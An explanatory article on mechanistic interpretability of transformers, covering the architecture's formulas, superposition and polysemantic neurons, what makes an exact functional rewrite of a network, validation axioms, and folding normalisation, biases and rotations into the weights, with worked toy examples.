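# Exact functional rewrites of neural networks as a route to interpretability

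## How a transformer computes and why it is hard to read

An exact rewrite of a trained neural network is derived from the network's weights and gives the same outputs on a stated set of inputs, but computes them through different intermediate quantities. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal numbers. Training sets these numbers, billions of them in a large model, without any explanation of what they do. The same function can also be written in many forms, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the form that runs fastest on a computer is probably not the easiest for a person to follow.

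Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. The usual kind, called decoder-only, reads a text from left to right and predicts what comes next. The formulas below describe the version in Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) sets out this version in full. Vectors are columns, $i$ and $j$ number the positions in the text, and $\ell$ numbers the layers.

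### The parts and their formulas

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column of $d$ numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the column for each token:

$$x_i^0 = W_E\, t_i$$

Here $t_i$ is a vector with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later layer adds its output. A layer makes two additions, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP (multilayer perceptron):

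$$y_i^\ell = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_h a_i^{\ell,h}, \qquad x_i^\ell = y_i^\ell + \mathrm{MLP}^\ell\big(N(y_i^\ell)\big)$$

The vector $a_i^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$, and $N$ is a normalisation step. Layers only add to the stream, so its final value $x_i^L$ is the embedding plus the outputs of all heads and all MLPs. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, $d = 4096$ and 32 heads per layer, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

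Normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range. In current models it acts on the copy that a head or MLP receives and leaves the stream itself alone. The two common versions are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)}} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\mathrm{var}(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's own coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. (Both formulas omit a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean, as *Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes.

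Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Write $n_i = N(x_i^{\ell-1})$ for the normalised input. Each head has three matrices that turn it into a query $q_i = W_Q n_i$, a key $k_i = W_K n_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V n_i$, all of length $d_{\text{head}}$, and a fourth, $W_O$, that maps the result back to length $d$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)}, \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

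The first formula is a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. Position $i$ attends only to itself and earlier positions. Llama also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which the formula omits. In Llama 3.1 8B, each group of four heads shares one $W_K$ and one $W_V$.

For the last step, program code usually instead stacks the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split this matrix into one block per head and obtained the sum above, with identical outputs. This small exact rewrite shows that the heads of a layer work independently of one another.

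The MLP processes each position separately. In its original form it has two matrices and an activation function $\phi$ between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(n) = W_{\text{out}}\, \phi(W_{\text{in}}\, n + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Each coordinate of the vector $\phi(\cdot)$ is a neuron. A row of $W_{\text{in}}$ holds a neuron's input weights, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction that the neuron adds to the stream. Three activation functions matter here:

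$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(u) = u \cdot P(Z \le u), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(u) = \frac{u}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

with $Z$ a standard normal random variable. ReLU cuts off sharply at zero; the other two are smooth curves close to it, and they dip slightly below zero for negative inputs. The original transformer used ReLU, while BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) recounts.

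Most current models use a gated layer called SwiGLU, among them Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, which *Prox* (2026) gives as representative examples. It has a third matrix and usually no biases:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(n) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, n) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, n\big)$$

A neuron's value is now the product of two functions of the same input, so it can be large and negative as well as large and positive. (Many papers write $W_{\text{down}}$ for $W_{\text{out}}$.) *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced this layer and compared it with older ones at equal parameter count. Log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A version with the product but no activation function achieved most of that improvement, reaching 1.648. Shazeer had no explanation for the results. Some models use mixture-of-experts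 layers, which hold many MLPs and send each token through a few of them.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, with one row per vocabulary entry, turns the stream into scores:

$$z_i = W_U\, N(x_i^L)$$

A softmax over these scores, called logits, gives the probability of each possible next token. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

These formulas are linear except for the attention weights, the neurons and the division inside $N$. Without these three nonlinearities, the whole network would be equivalent to multiplication by a single matrix.

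### One token through one layer

This example uses the prompt "green tea" and a toy model with invented numbers. The model has $d = 2$, one layer, one head with $d_{\text{head}} = 1$, two ReLU neurons, no biases, and RMSNorm with $\gamma = 1$. The embedding of "green" is $(1, -1)$ and that of "tea" is $(1, 1)$. Both have a root mean square of 1, so the first normalisation leaves them unchanged.

Let $W_Q = (1, 0)$, $W_K = (0, -0.55)$ and $W_V = (0, -4)$. The query at "tea" is 1, and the keys are 0.55 for "green" and −0.55 for "tea". Since the query is 1, the scores equal the keys. The softmax turns them into attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The values are 4 and −4, so the weighted sum is $0.75 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 4 = 2$. If $W_O$ is the column $(0, 3)$, the head adds $(0, 6)$, changing the stream at "tea" from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 7)$.

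The root mean square of $(1, 7)$ is 5, so the MLP receives $(0.2, 1.4)$. The first neuron has input weights $(1, 2)$ and computes $0.2 + 2.8 = 3$. The second has input weights $(2, -1)$ and computes $0.4 - 1.4 = -1$, which ReLU sets to 0. (With SiLU the two neurons would output 2.86 and −0.27, so the second would still add a small amount to the stream.) The first neuron's output direction is $(2, -2)$, so it adds $(6, -6)$, and the stream ends at $(7, 1)$.

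The final normalisation gives $(1.4, 0.2)$. Suppose there are three candidates for the next token: "cup", with unembedding row $(2, 1)$, "leaf" with $(1, -2)$ and "car" with $(-1, 2)$. Their logits are 3, 1 and −1, and their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

### Why the weights are hard to read

We can inspect every step of that calculation and still not know why "cup" follows "green tea". The first neuron has input weights 1 and 2, but what it detects depends on what the two coordinates of the stream represent, which the model does not record. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled program. A reader cannot understand an instruction such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` are, or a weight without understanding the activations it connects. Activations at the two ends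 of a transformer correspond to tokens, but a weight in layer 20 connects unnamed quantities computed by earlier layers.

The individual coordinates of the stream are not natural things to name because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, one can rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. Rotating the toy model by 45 degrees in this way changes the first neuron's input weights from $(1, 2)$ to $(-0.71, 2.12)$, but its activation is still 3 and all three logits stay the same.

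Large models also store values in the residual stream that have little to do with the current token. Sun and colleagues studied "massive activations", which are several orders of magnitude larger than the other values and appear in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In Qwen3 8B, the MLP in layer 7 adds them, and the MLPs in the last two layers, 35 and 36, cancel them. In the layers between, they make the normalised vectors at those tokens nearly constant, so these vectors work more like extra parameters than like information about the text.

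Neurons look more promising than the stream's axes, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and rotating the neurons would therefore change the output. But many neurons stand for more than one thing, so a person can't give each neuron a single label and then read the weights between the labels. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that one neuron in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

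Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define polysemanticity causally. Under their definition, a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour for both.

How bad the problem is depends on which activations one looks at. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested neurons of Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model, treating the positive and negative values of each gated neuron as two separate units. They scored how clearly the texts that activate a unit belong to one recognisable kind. On the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as features from transcoders, which are learned replacements for an MLP. On samples from the whole range of activation, neurons scored clearly lower, and a neuron's weaker activations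 formed several coherent clusters. Even the results on the strongest activations call for caution, because Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), as reported in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for real neurons.

The leading explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is in French") than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In a small example from Shi and colleagues, two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and a single number $s = f_1 - f_2$ stores both. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$ recovers $f_2$, except when both features are present. At $p = 0.01$ that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the ReLU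 readout recovers 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training alone produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When features were rare, it kept more than two, in overlapping directions, and the ReLU filtered out most of the resulting interference. Real transformers are under pressure to do something similar. Halfway through a 50-layer model whose MLPs each have four neurons per dimension of the stream, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

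The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but it is an inference that it also happens in large language models. Polysemantic neurons have other possible causes. Two features in perpendicular directions will both activate the same neurons if those directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Random initialisation can put several features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Bricken and colleagues also give an example in which sharing a neuron lowers the loss. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron, exactly one of four equally likely features is present at a time, and each feature predicts a different next token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature only, and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. This matters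 in practice because a method that looks for overlapping directions assumes that they exist.

### Rewriting and replacing

One way to make a transformer easier to read is to rewrite it in a different form that computes the same function. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues showed that merging the matrices of each head in an attention-only transformer gives formulas that relate tokens directly to tokens, which removes most of the unnamed quantities in between. Bricken and colleagues argued that this way of avoiding the hidden states stops working once a model contains even one MLP with ReLU neurons. MLPs can also be rewritten exactly, but some of these rewrites hold only in one region of input space or for a single input.

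The other response is to train a replacement model, a network that imitates parts of the original with only a few of its units active at a time. The usual building block is the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active layer trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. People can label many of the transcoder's units, but its output only approximates the MLP's.

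## What makes a rewrite exact, and what follows from exactness

### Definition and scope

In symbols, a form $g$ derived from the weights of a trained network $f$ is an exact rewrite of $f$ on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$g(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S$$

The condition on the weights excludes trained imitations such as replacement models. The set $S$ is the scope of the rewrite, which can be all inputs, one region of input space, or a single input. The "green tea" toy model above has an example of each.

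If an attention head multiplies by the row $W_V = (0, -4)$ and later by the column $W_O = (0, 3)$, one can replace both with their product, a 2 × 2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is −12. This rewrite is exact on all inputs because matrix multiplication is associative.

The MLP has a simpler formula on one region of its inputs. On "green tea" its first neuron is on and its second is off, as they are for every MLP input $(n_1, n_2)$ with $n_1 + 2n_2 > 0$ and $2n_1 - n_2 < 0$. For all of these inputs, the MLP multiplies the direction $(2, -2)$ by $n_1 + 2n_2$. This formula is wrong at $(1, 0)$, where the second neuron is also on, because it leaves out that neuron's contribution.

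Elhage and colleagues freeze the attention weights for a single input by running the model once, storing the weights, and reusing them in a second run. In the toy model, the weights are 0.75 for "green" and 0.25 for "tea". The head then takes a fixed weighted average of the two normalised embeddings and multiplies it by the merged matrix, which gives $(0, 6)$ as before. If another word replaces "green", the true attention weights will usually change and the stored ones will give the wrong answer.

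A single-input rewrite also supports fewer conclusions. Two functions that agree throughout a region have the same derivatives inside it, but agreement at one point doesn't guarantee the same derivatives there. Take $f(x) = x^2$ and freeze one of the two factors at $x = 3$, so that $g(x) = 3x$. Both equal 9 at $x = 3$, but the slope of $f$ is 6 and the slope of $g$ is 3. If the input changes slightly, $g$ therefore predicts only about half the actual change in $f$.

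### Algebra and rounding

The equality in the definition is between real numbers, but computers round, so the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, adding them in that order gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first, then 0.0027, gives exactly 1.

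Such differences can change a whole answer, because one different token affects everything the model writes after it. Yuan and colleagues ran unmodified models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always choosing the most probable next token. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in a 32-bit format.

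A network would not always be an exact rewrite of itself by a bit-for-bit standard, so "exact" means algebraically equal, and a numerical test should check that the remaining differences are no larger than rounding can explain. Higher precision helps because it shrinks rounding errors but doesn't hide mistakes in the algebra. Kim (2026) ran such a check in *Same Function, Different Gradients* after rescaling the weights of several models in ways that cancel out algebraically. No classifier changed a predicted label. The only change among the language models was in one GPT-2-large comparison, where 0.0492% of next-token predictions differed.

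### From equal outputs to an explanation

The argument for reading exact rewrites has four premises:

1. The rewrite gives the network's outputs on every input in scope.
2. So whatever someone proves about its outputs there holds of the network.
3. Its intermediate quantities correspond to quantities that the network computes.
4. A person can read them.

Therefore, reading the rewrite explains the network.

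Algebra settles whether a rewrite has the same outputs as the original network. If it does, proofs about the rewrite's outputs also hold for the original, but strictly only when both are computed in real arithmetic rather than floating point. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point sums and change their predictions in a chosen computing environment. Verification programs that used real arithmetic missed these changes. The networks were deliberate attacks, so the gap between real and floating-point outputs should be much smaller in an ordinary network, but a proof about a rewrite in real arithmetic still doesn't account for it.

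The claim about intermediate quantities does not follow from equal outputs. Suppose someone adds two neurons with identical input weights and opposite output weights to the toy MLP. Their contributions cancel on every input, so the new network computes exactly the same function as the old one. But its hidden layer now has two extra activations, which could respond to anything. If they responded to French text, a reader would find French detectors that the original network did not have.

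Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied parameter changes that preserve the function of a network with one hidden layer. They compared networks by which inputs produce similar hidden activations. Some networks that computed exactly the same function had nearly uncorrelated similarity patterns, while some that computed different functions had highly correlated ones. Under certain conditions, choosing the version of a network with the smallest weights removes this ambiguity. That helps a researcher who can choose the version, but it does not establish which quantities a given trained network computes.

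So each rewrite needs its own argument for the correspondence. There is a good argument for merging $W_O$ and $W_V$, because the merge preserves the attention weights and the head's output and removes only the value vector between the two matrices. The numbers in that vector were partly arbitrary, since *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that the attention output determines only the product of the two matrices. In the toy model, $W_V = (0, -2)$ with $W_O = (0, 6)$ would give the same outputs as the original pair, but the weighted sum of values would be 1 instead of 2.

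Only testing can show whether a person can understand the rewritten network. Algebra can show that a quantity is the same in the original network and the rewrite, but someone still has to examine that quantity, say what it represents, and test that description on new inputs.

### Exact rewrites that explain little

Some exact rewrites don't make a network easier to understand. For example, reordering the hidden neurons of an MLP together with their weights preserves its output for any activation function. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ orderings, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. For 512 neurons, this number has 1,167 digits.

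Another is to scale a ReLU neuron. If $w$ holds its input weights, $v$ is its output direction and $c$ is any positive number, then

$$\frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\, w \cdot n) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot n)$$

With $c = 10$, the first neuron of the toy model has input weights $(10, 20)$ and activation 30 instead of 3, and the logits stay the same. GELU and SiLU do not scale in proportion to their input, so the identity fails for them. In a SwiGLU layer, we can still multiply a row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by $c$ and divide the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ by $c$.

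These changes are called weight symmetries. A survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), sorts them by scope, from those that preserve the outputs on all possible data to those that preserve them on a subset. The list of symmetries may be incomplete even for ReLU networks. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), some weight settings have only the permutation and scaling symmetries, others have more, and nobody has fully worked out which are which.

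These rewrites explain nothing, but they can mislead anyone who judges importance from the weights. Multiplying a head's $W_Q$ by $c$ and dividing its $W_K$ by $c$ leaves every logit unchanged, but it divides the loss gradient for $W_Q$ by $c$ and multiplies the gradient for $W_K$ by $c$. Researchers use the size of such gradients to decide which heads to remove. Kim used this method to remove 22 heads from each of two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions. The two selections differed in four heads, and one pruned model scored 50.92% while the other scored 94.84%. Kim also proved that, as long as the gradients aren't zero, suitable scalings can rank the heads in any order. Removing each head and measuring the change in the output avoids the problem. In all 66 of Kim's layer-by-layer comparisons, that method picked the same top three heads in both versions.

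A stored correction can make any approximation exact on a single input. If $g$ approximates $f$, we can run both on an input $x$ and store the difference $e = f(x) - g(x)$. Then $g(x) + e$ equals $f(x)$. This works for every $g$, including one that always outputs zero, in which case $e = f(x)$. Circuit tracing, which follows one input through a replacement model, uses error terms like this, so the important quantity there is the size of those terms. Extending the correction to all inputs would require the function $f - g$, and computing that requires the original network.

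The extreme case is a complete lookup table, which has one row for every possible input and is exact but has no intermediate steps to read. For ten-token prompts and a vocabulary of 50,000, it would have about $10^{47}$ rows. Much smaller exact forms can also be hard to understand. Elhage and colleagues derived a token-to-token form of a one-layer attention-only model in which a single table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries. They concluded that no "algorithmic mystery" remained, but that the model was far too large to hold in mind. They compared this kind of understanding to knowing what it means to query a large database.

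### Standards that cover the steps

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) proposed axioms that test the steps of an interpretation as well as its outputs. They divided the network into components, such as layers, and the interpretation into the same number of steps. Here $s_i$ denotes the network's activations after $i$ components, $h_i$ is step $i$ of the interpretation, and $\hat{s}_i$ is the interpretation's state after $i$ steps. A function $\alpha_i$ translates activations into the interpretation's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. Each axiom must hold at every step, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ over a stated distribution of inputs.

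| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(s_i) = \hat{s}_i$: run from the start, the interpretation reaches the same state as the network |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(s_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(s_{i-1}))$: one step from the network's previous state leads to its next state |
| Prefix replaceability | The final output stays the same if $\gamma_i(\hat{s}_i)$ replaces $s_i$ |
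| Component replaceability | The final output stays the same if $\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(s_{i-1})))$ replaces $s_i$ |

Testing components one at a time is not enough, because their errors can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, with no overlap between steps, the whole chain is wrong on every input. Exactness guarantees only equal outputs, which is prefix equivalence at the last step alone.

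Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables. In their interpretation, the first layer reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer test the formula under different assignments of true and false, and the output is yes if any of these neurons is active. They described the neurons in two ways, as simple lists of assignments and as decision trees. The lists matched the model's outputs better, with an error of at most 0.3% against 1.3% for the trees, but were worse at predicting which neurons would be active, with an error of up to 31% against 18%. Checking only the outputs would therefore have favoured the description that was less accurate about the neurons.

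The axioms leave several choices to the researcher, including how to divide the network into components and when to count two states as equal. If one treats the whole network as a single component, all four axioms reduce to a comparison of outputs. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published interpretation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The interpretation matched the network perfectly when they counted intermediate states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they instead rounded the values in the second component to one decimal place, $\varepsilon$ was 1, the worst possible result. The axioms do not cover readability, which Palumbo and colleagues regard as subjective and specific to each domain.

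Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, addressed a related problem: when do two interpretations describe the same computation? Their answer uses implementations. An implementation of an interpretation $A$ is any network computation that $A$ describes faithfully, given a permitted set $\Pi$ of ways to match the network's variables to those of $A$. Write $\Pi^{-1}(A)$ for the set of all implementations. Two interpretations are equivalent up to $\varepsilon$ if

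$$d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\, \Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big) < \varepsilon$$

The Hausdorff distance $d_H$ between two sets is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. If it is small, then roughly every network that fits either description also fits the other or comes close.

The definition needs a fixed level of detail. Any network fits the one-step description "compute the output from the input", so two networks with equal outputs always share that description. Sun and Toneva proved that interpretive equivalence reduces to functional equivalence if one can choose any level of detail. Likewise, someone who says that an exact rewrite follows the network's own steps has to say which steps, because otherwise the claim adds nothing beyond the outputs being equal.

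Comparing all implementations is impractical, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from how similar the hidden activations of sampled implementations are. They tested their score on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and produced 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting and a duplicate-finding algorithm scored 0.01. The right answer was known in advance for these networks, but for pretrained language models they had to rely on earlier circuit analyses, which had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different circuits to complete sentences such as "John gave the drink to". The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two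 families and 0.13 between them.

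## Folding biases, normalisation and adjacent matrices into the weights

The simplest exact rewrites of a transformer are folds, which absorb one operation into the weights next to it. Merging $W_V$ and $W_O$ in the toy model was one example. The folds below also preserve the model's output on all inputs, and they leave a reader fewer quantities to track.

### Biases and gains

A bias becomes an ordinary column of weights if the input has an extra coordinate that always equals 1:

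$$W n + b = \begin{pmatrix} W & b \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} n \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used this fold on attention heads and MLPs so that they could analyse weights and biases together as one matrix. For attention, multiplying out a query and a key with biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$ gives four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = n_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K n_j + n_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top W_K n_j + b_Q^\top b_K$$

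The second and fourth terms are the same for every position $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. Only these terms contain the key bias, so it never affects the output. (This fails in models that rotate queries and keys by position, as Llama does.) The third term raises or lowers the score of position $j$ by the same amount for every query.

A value bias $b_V$ passes through attention unchanged, because the attention weights add up to 1:

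$$\sum_j A_{ij}(W_V n_j + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V n_j + b_V$$

Each head therefore adds the constant vector $W_O b_V$ whatever it attends to. One can set all the value biases to zero and add these constants to the output bias of the attention layer, which becomes $b_O + \sum_h W_O^h b_V^h$. Without this fold, the measured size of a head's output includes a constant that doesn't depend on the text.

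Normalisation is harder. Batch normalisation, an older method common in image models, is the easy case. It subtracts a mean $m$ and divides by a standard deviation $s$ for each coordinate, and after training both are fixed numbers. The whole operation then folds into the next matrix:

$$W\Big(\gamma \odot \frac{x - m}{s} + \beta\Big) + b = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma/s)\, x + W(\beta - \gamma \odot m/s) + b$$

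Here $\mathrm{diag}(\cdot)$ is a matrix with the given vector on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Transformers usually use LayerNorm or RMSNorm instead, which compute their statistics afresh from each vector. Write $\hat{x}$ for the vector after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. The learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ still fold:

$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = (W\,\mathrm{diag}\,\gamma)\,\hat{x} + (W\beta + b)$$

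Every matrix that multiplies the normalised vector needs this change. In an attention layer these are $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and in a SwiGLU layer they are $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$.

Suppose a LayerNorm with $\gamma = (2, 1, 3)$ and $\beta = (1, 0, -1)$ receives the vector $x = (5, 2, 2)$ and feeds a neuron with input weights $(3, 1, 1)$ and bias 1. The mean of $x$ is 3, so the centred vector is $(2, -1, -1)$. Dividing by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{2}$, gives $\hat{x} = (1.414, -0.707, -0.707)$. In the original form, the gain and bias turn this into $(3.828, -0.707, -3.121)$, and the neuron computes $11.484 - 0.707 - 3.121 + 1 = 8.66$. In the folded form, the weights are $(6, 1, 3)$ and the bias is $3 + 0 - 1 + 1 = 3$, so the neuron computes $8.484 - 0.707 - 2.121 + 3 = 8.66$, as before. The folded weights show that the neuron weights the third coordinate of $\hat{x}$ three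 times as heavily as the second, which is not visible in the original weights, where the two are equal.

### Mean subtraction

Subtracting the mean is also linear. If $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones, then

$$x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1} = P x, \qquad P = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The matrix $P$ removes the part of a vector that lies along $\mathbf{1}$ and keeps the rest. If every head, every MLP and the unembedding apply LayerNorm before they read the residual stream, none of them ever uses that part. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, used this fact to convert LayerNorm models into RMSNorm models in three steps:

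1. Subtract from each embedding its own mean.
2. Multiply by $P$ every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, so that $W_O$ becomes $P W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ becomes $P W_{\text{out}}$.
3. Replace each LayerNorm with RMSNorm.

After the first two steps, everything that enters the stream has a mean of zero, so the stream does too. The variance of a zero-mean vector equals its mean square, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm have the same formula here. The last coordinate of such a vector is minus the sum of the others, so $d - 1$ numbers per position are enough to represent the stream.

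Jiang and colleagues wanted speed rather than readability, and their conversion cut running time by 1% to 10%. Rounding keeps the stream's mean from being exactly zero, but converting ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, did not change its accuracy on the ImageNet validation set.

On the reading side, adding a constant to all of a neuron's folded weights likewise changes nothing, because $\hat{x}$ has a mean of zero. Subtracting their mean from the weights $(6, 1, 3)$ gives $(2.67, -2.33, -0.33)$ and the same result, 8.66. The weight on the second coordinate is now negative, which is more informative because raising that coordinate lowers the neuron's value when the division is held fixed. This happens because raising it also raises the mean, which lowers the other two centred values.

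### Why the division stays

Every step of LayerNorm or RMSNorm can be folded into the weights except the division by the vector's own size. Doubling $x$ leaves $\hat{x}$ unchanged but would double the output of any matrix, so no fixed matrix can replace this division. In the "green tea" model, the normalisation divides by 1 before the head and by 5 before the MLP, and these numbers would be different for other prompts.

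The division is only a limited obstacle to folding because the divisor is a single number for each position, and multiplying by a number commutes with multiplying by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues therefore fold everything else into the weights and treat the division as a multiplier that varies with the input. They note that contributions passing through different layers have different multipliers, which makes them hard to compare. Many researchers freeze the divisor at its value on one input, which is exact only for that input.

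The first layer is an exception. If the model does not add position information to the stream, the first attention layer receives only vectors from the embedding table, so one can normalise each vector in advance and store the results in a second table for that layer to use.

### Conditions and software defaults

These folds assume that normalisation comes directly before each attention layer and MLP, as in most current models. The original transformer instead normalised after each addition, so the normalised vector went into the next layer and also stayed in the stream. Moving the gain into the next layer's weights would therefore remove it from the stream. Jiang and colleagues found that mean subtraction in such models requires an extra centring step if the normalisation has gains and biases.

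A second condition is that the rewritten model must store the embedding $W_E$ and the unembedding $W_U$ as separate tables, because folding the final gain turns $W_U$ into $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}\,\gamma$ but must leave $W_E$ unchanged. Some models, including GPT-2, use one table for both to save memory, so rewriting them requires a second table.

In models trained with RMSNorm, such as Llama, the gain can be folded into the weights, but the centring steps do not apply. The residual streams of these models generally have a nonzero mean, which the models can use.

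Interpretability software often performs these folds automatically. By default, the older loader in TransformerLens, a widely used Python library, folded the gains and biases of normalisation and centred the matrices that write to the stream. It also centred the unembedding, which subtracts the average logit from every logit. In the "green tea" model this changes the logits from 3, 1 and −1 to 2, 0 and −2. This step is an exact rewrite of the model's probabilities but not of its logits.

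Version 3.0 reversed the default, so the new loader keeps the original weights unless the user asks for processing (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Two people studying the same model can therefore see different weights and activations, depending on their version and settings. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, methods that trace logits back to single components give wrong attributions on raw weights.

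In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding difference can grow much larger by sending a token to a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends leaving these models' weights unprocessed.

### Rotating the residual stream

Once the gains are in the weights, one can rotate the whole residual stream. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which means that $Q^\top Q = I$ and that multiplying by $Q$ preserves lengths. RMSNorm without a gain only divides by a length, up to a constant, so

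$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$$

Rotating the residual stream by $Q$ means replacing every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream, including the embedding, with $QW$, and every matrix $W$ that reads from it with $WQ^\top$. Each reading matrix then computes $WQ^\top Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, which equals the original $W\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$. The RMSNorm gains must be folded into the weights first, as *QuaRot* (2024) points out, because they scale individual coordinates and a rotation mixes the coordinates. LayerNorm models must first be converted to RMSNorm models. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the failure of arbitrary rotations in LayerNorm models to mean subtraction, which singles out the direction $\mathbf{1}$.

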